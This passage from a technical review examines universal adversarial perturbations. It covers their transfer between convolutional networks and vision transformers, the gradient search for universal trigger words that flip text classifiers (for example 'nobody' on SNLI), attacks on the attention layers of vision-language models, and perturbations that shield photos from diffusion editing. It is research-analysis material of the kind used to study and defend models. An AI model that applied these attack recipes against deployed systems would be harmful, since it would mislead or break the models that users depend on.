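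Filling in the last row would help, but the networks would still share both of those. A more informative test, also missing, would use networks that share neither. The nearest existing experiment is Co and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and stylised training pictures. The UAP from their ordinary ResNet-50 did little to the ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures but still worked on VGG-19, which was trained on ordinary ones. A new random start can hardly explain this contrast, since VGG-19 had one too. On this evidence, the textures in the training pictures matter more than the architecture, at least among convolutional networks. The importance of texture would also explain why moving from ImageNet to Places-205 did so little damage, because photographs of scenes and objects contain similar textures.

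A complete experiment would train several networks with convolution and several without it, on both ordinary and retextured versions of the same pictures. It would then compute a UAP on each network and test it on all the others, using one fixed set of photographs. Training several networks of each kind would show how much of any drop in a UAP's effect comes from random initialization alone. If UAPs transferred between networks with and without convolution when both were trained on ordinary photographs, convolution could not be the main cause.

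## Transformers, text models and image generators

Such a test requires networks without convolution, and vision transformers come close. They learn from ordinary photographs, but combine the parts of an image through a mechanism called attention instead of a stack of small filters. Language models, many image generators and models that answer questions about pictures also use attention.

### How attention differs from convolution

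A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and describes each patch by a list of numbers called a token. From each token, an attention layer computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The output for a patch is a weighted average of the values of all patches, and the patches whose keys best match its query count most:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

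Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A convolutional filter combines neighbouring pixels with weights that stay the same for every image. Attention averages values with weights that depend on the image, and training fixes only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

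Self-attention breaks a condition of the theorem behind IntriUAP, which requires that no nonlinear part of the network can enlarge a change to its input. Suppose three patches have the tokens 0, t and −t, and each patch's query, key and value equal its token. All match scores for the first patch are 0, so each patch gets a weight of a third and the output is 0. If the first token rises to a small number ε, the weights shift towards the second patch and the output becomes about ε(1 + 2t²)/3. The output therefore changes by about as much as the token when t = 1, and by about 67 times as much when t = 10.

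Transformers normally rescale their tokens before each attention layer, which limits t, but the stretch factor can still exceed 1. An attacker could align a perturbation with the top singular vectors of a transformer's weight matrices, but the theorem would be no reason to expect the attack to work. Yan and Tian tested only convolutional networks.

The argument that the most stretched directions are waves also fails for transformers, because it requires every position to use the same weights, and attention weights differ between patches and between images. The step that turns patches into tokens applies one matrix to every patch, like a convolution. But it moves 16 pixels at a time, so its top singular vector can combine up to 256 waves.

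Transformers may still be sensitive to waves for other reasons. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), three vision transformers lost accuracy faster than a ResNet did under slight changes to the phases (crest positions) of the waves that make up an image.

### Fooling rates on vision transformers

Lee and colleagues ran two data-free attacks, their own PSP-UAP and the older TRM-UAP, on the vision transformer DeiT3 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, both from 2022. The last column is the average for AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

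| UAP computed on | Attack | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRM-UAP | 40.71% | 10.10% | 34.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | 86.57% | 13.94% | 59.49% |
| DeiT3 | TRM-UAP | 14.18% | 6.73% | 36.01% |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | 19.98% | 9.54% | 43.05% |

PSP-UAP therefore works about as well on a modern convolutional network as on the older ones, but barely affects DeiT3. The attack must be part of the reason, because the perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B fooled DeiT3 more often than the one computed on DeiT3 itself. That should not happen if the attack had found DeiT3's weakest directions. Lee and colleagues point out that both methods were designed for convolutional networks, and suspect that UAPs transfer poorly to vision transformers whether or not the attacker uses images.

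The perturbation computed on DeiT3, which has no convolution, fooled the five older convolutional networks 43% of the time. DeiT3 itself resisted the perturbation, so this result doesn't show that the two kinds of network share a weakness. The older networks also fail on simple textures such as Perlin noise, and the perturbation may affect them in the same way.

Attacks designed for transformers target attention. *Inheritance Attention Matrix-Based Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Vision Transformers*, for example, describes a UAP that disrupts the attention weights the network uses to combine information from all patches. The highest success rates come from attacks on the transformers inside vision-language models. One such attack, using 200,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16, changed roughly 90% or more of the answers. Transformers are therefore vulnerable to UAPs, although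 this attack used far more photographs and a larger perturbation budget than is usual for classifiers.

The architecture's contribution is harder to determine. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and MLP-Mixer more vulnerable to universal attacks. MLP-Mixer has no attention and mixes information between patches with fully connected layers, so a network can be sensitive to UAPs without the usual stack of convolutional filters. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* warns that early claims about robust transformers often relied on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Such comparisons change the training data along with the architecture.

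Training can matter a great deal even when the architecture stays the same. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested visible patches, developed against convolutional networks, that hide people from a classifier. The patches succeeded 66.4% of the time on one version of a transformer and 40.0% on another with the same design. The study attributes the difference to the more robust version's larger training dataset, ImageNet-21k. But according to the weaker version's public description, it was also trained on ImageNet-21k first and then on ordinary ImageNet, so the extra training may have made it weaker. The result also may not carry over to UAPs, which are faint perturbations rather than visible patches.

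### Trigger words

For text, the link to the training data is much easier to check. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short word sequences that change a model's answer when placed in front of almost any input. These universal triggers are the text version of targeted UAPs, with a limit on the number of words instead of on pixel changes. A trigger is plainly visible, unlike a faint pattern in a photograph.

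An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, but language models represent each word by a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a trigger such as "the the the" and place it in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the average gradient ∇L of the loss for the target class with respect to each trigger word's vector e.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with vector e′, estimate the change in the loss as (e′ − e)·∇L.
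4. Try the words with the lowest estimates, keep the best combinations, and repeat with another batch.

Suppose "the" has the vector (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). Replacing it with a word at (−1, 1) should lower the loss by 3, while a word at (1, 0) should raise it by 2.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded sentiment words from their triggers, since a review that starts with "awful" may deserve a negative label. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

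They also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered the accuracy of one model, ESIM, on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. It lowered another model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%, although they had not used that model to find the word.

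To find out where this sensitivity came from, they measured how strongly each word in the second sentences is associated with each label in the dataset:

PMI = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) )

If 90% of the sentences containing a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all sentences, its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "contradiction" is log(0.9/0.333) ≈ 1. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and other words with a high PMI also worked as triggers. For a third model, "no", "tv" and "naked" each lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. An attacker could therefore find triggers by counting words in the dataset, without using the model.

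Triggers rarely turned contradictions into entailments. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

### Triggers without text

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, find triggers using only the trained model. They adapt the class impressions first used for images. Starting from a row of "the", they replace words until the model assigns the text to a chosen class with high confidence. For positive reviews, this produced strings such as "energizes captivated enthrall". They then run the search of Wallace and colleagues on 300 or 400 of these artificial texts, in place of 900 real reviews or 9,000 real sentence pairs. The table shows the model's accuracy with the best trigger of each kind:

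| True class | No trigger | Trigger from real text | Data-free trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Negative review | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Entailment | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Neutral | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Contradiction | 79% | 64% | 66% |

Real text gave the attacker almost no advantage. On entailment pairs, both methods found the same word, "nobody". The figures for reviews probably overstate the weakness, because the triggers for positive reviews, "worthless endurance useless" and "useless endurance useless", plainly contain sentiment words. Singla and colleagues report removing such words from the vocabulary.

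The only transformer in the study was ALBERT, which classified pairs of sentences by whether they mean the same thing. Data-free triggers lowered its accuracy from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other. The study's text describes both drops as more than 70%, which doesn't match these figures. ALBERT resisted the triggers better than the sentiment and SNLI models did on most classes, but its task was also different.

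Words in the class impressions tended to have a high PMI with their class, and some worked as triggers on their own. Singla and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get triggers from either the model or its training data. This is much more direct evidence that the data causes the triggers than anything available for images, because researchers can count how often "nobody" occurs with each label. The evidence is still only a correlation, but retraining the same model on a version of SNLI in which "nobody" is equally common under every label would show whether the trigger stops working.

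Later work has focused on making triggers harder to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that people find natural. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment analysis, and also retrains models on the triggers as a defence.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model typically has an image encoder, usually a transformer, that processes a photograph and passes the result to a language model along with a question. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) looked for UAPs that transfer between such models, datasets and tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues asked which part of the encoder an attacker should target in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*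 (2024). Their attack, VEV-UAP, was originally called Doubly-UAP.

They computed separate perturbations to change the queries, keys, values or attention weights as much as possible, measured by the angle between clean and perturbed vectors. They then asked each model to name the main object in a picture and counted an attack as successful if the answer's meaning changed enough. Perturbing the values in the middle layers worked best on all three models:

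| Layers whose values the attack changes | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the weakness is concentrated in the middle layers. This fits LLaVA-1.5 well, but on Qwen2.5-VL every choice of layers is about equally effective. The low rates for "all" show that the objective also matters, since "all" includes the middle layers. A perturbation can score well on the objective by changing many values that hardly affect the answer. For two vision transformers that only classify images, the sparse singular vector attack worked best on the first encoder layer, so transformers don't have one layer that is best for every attack.

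In the main experiments, VEV-UAP changed between 89.9% and 97.5% of answers on five models. Some answers differ between two runs even without an attack, and for MiniGPT-4, 42.5% did. The attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on a set of questions about pictures from 80.0 to 0.3, and the model often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases.

Under the attack, the value vectors of different photographs became increasingly alike. This resembles what happens in convolutional classifiers, where a strong UAP outweighs the photograph, and the same explanation seems to hold for transformers.

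One perturbation worked on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which use different language models but the same trained image encoder. Kim and colleagues take such transfer as a sign of an "architecture-level property", but the weakness could equally come from the encoder's training data.

### Protecting pictures from image generators

In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a UAP as a defence. A photographer adds it to a picture so that an image generator can't edit the picture convincingly. They attack Stable Diffusion, which starts from a noisy version of the picture and removes the noise step by step while following a text prompt. In its cross-attention layers, the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the prompt.

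The perturbation makes the generator treat any photograph as a picture of a chosen object, such as a tiger. With the prompt "tiger", the generator's cross-attention outputs for the perturbed photograph should match those for a real picture of a tiger. The main loss is the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, summed over the layers. A second term pushes the outputs for the perturbed photograph away from those for the original. The perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 10.

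The full method uses 10,000 captioned pictures. The data-free version replaces them with jigsaw images, uses one tiger picture that Stable Diffusion generated itself, and drops the second term. The table shows how much the perturbation changes the edited result, on a scale of perceptual distance where higher values mean better protection:

| Editing model | Jigsaw images | Real images, same loss | Real images, both terms |
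|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (attacked) | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.606 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.565 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.643 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.464 | 0.514 | 0.527 |

Without real images, the score on the attacked model is about 5% lower when the loss function stays the same, and about 8% lower than with the full method. On InstructPix2Pix, removing the images alone lowers the score by about 10%. The figures for the other two models are less certain because the study elsewhere reports lower data-free scores for them, 0.509 and 0.597.

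The data-free version also beat universal versions of three older protections, which scored 0.452 to 0.548 on the attacked model. Methods that compute a new perturbation for each picture scored 0.490 to 0.584 with a larger budget of 16.

These results show that the person computing the perturbation needs no photographs. But the generator learned what a tiger looks like from its training pictures, and the target image it generates brings some of that knowledge into the computation. The transfer between models doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture either, since all four models belong to the Stable Diffusion family and combine convolution with attention. Neither Lee, Choi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues retrained a model on different pictures to see whether its UAPs changed.
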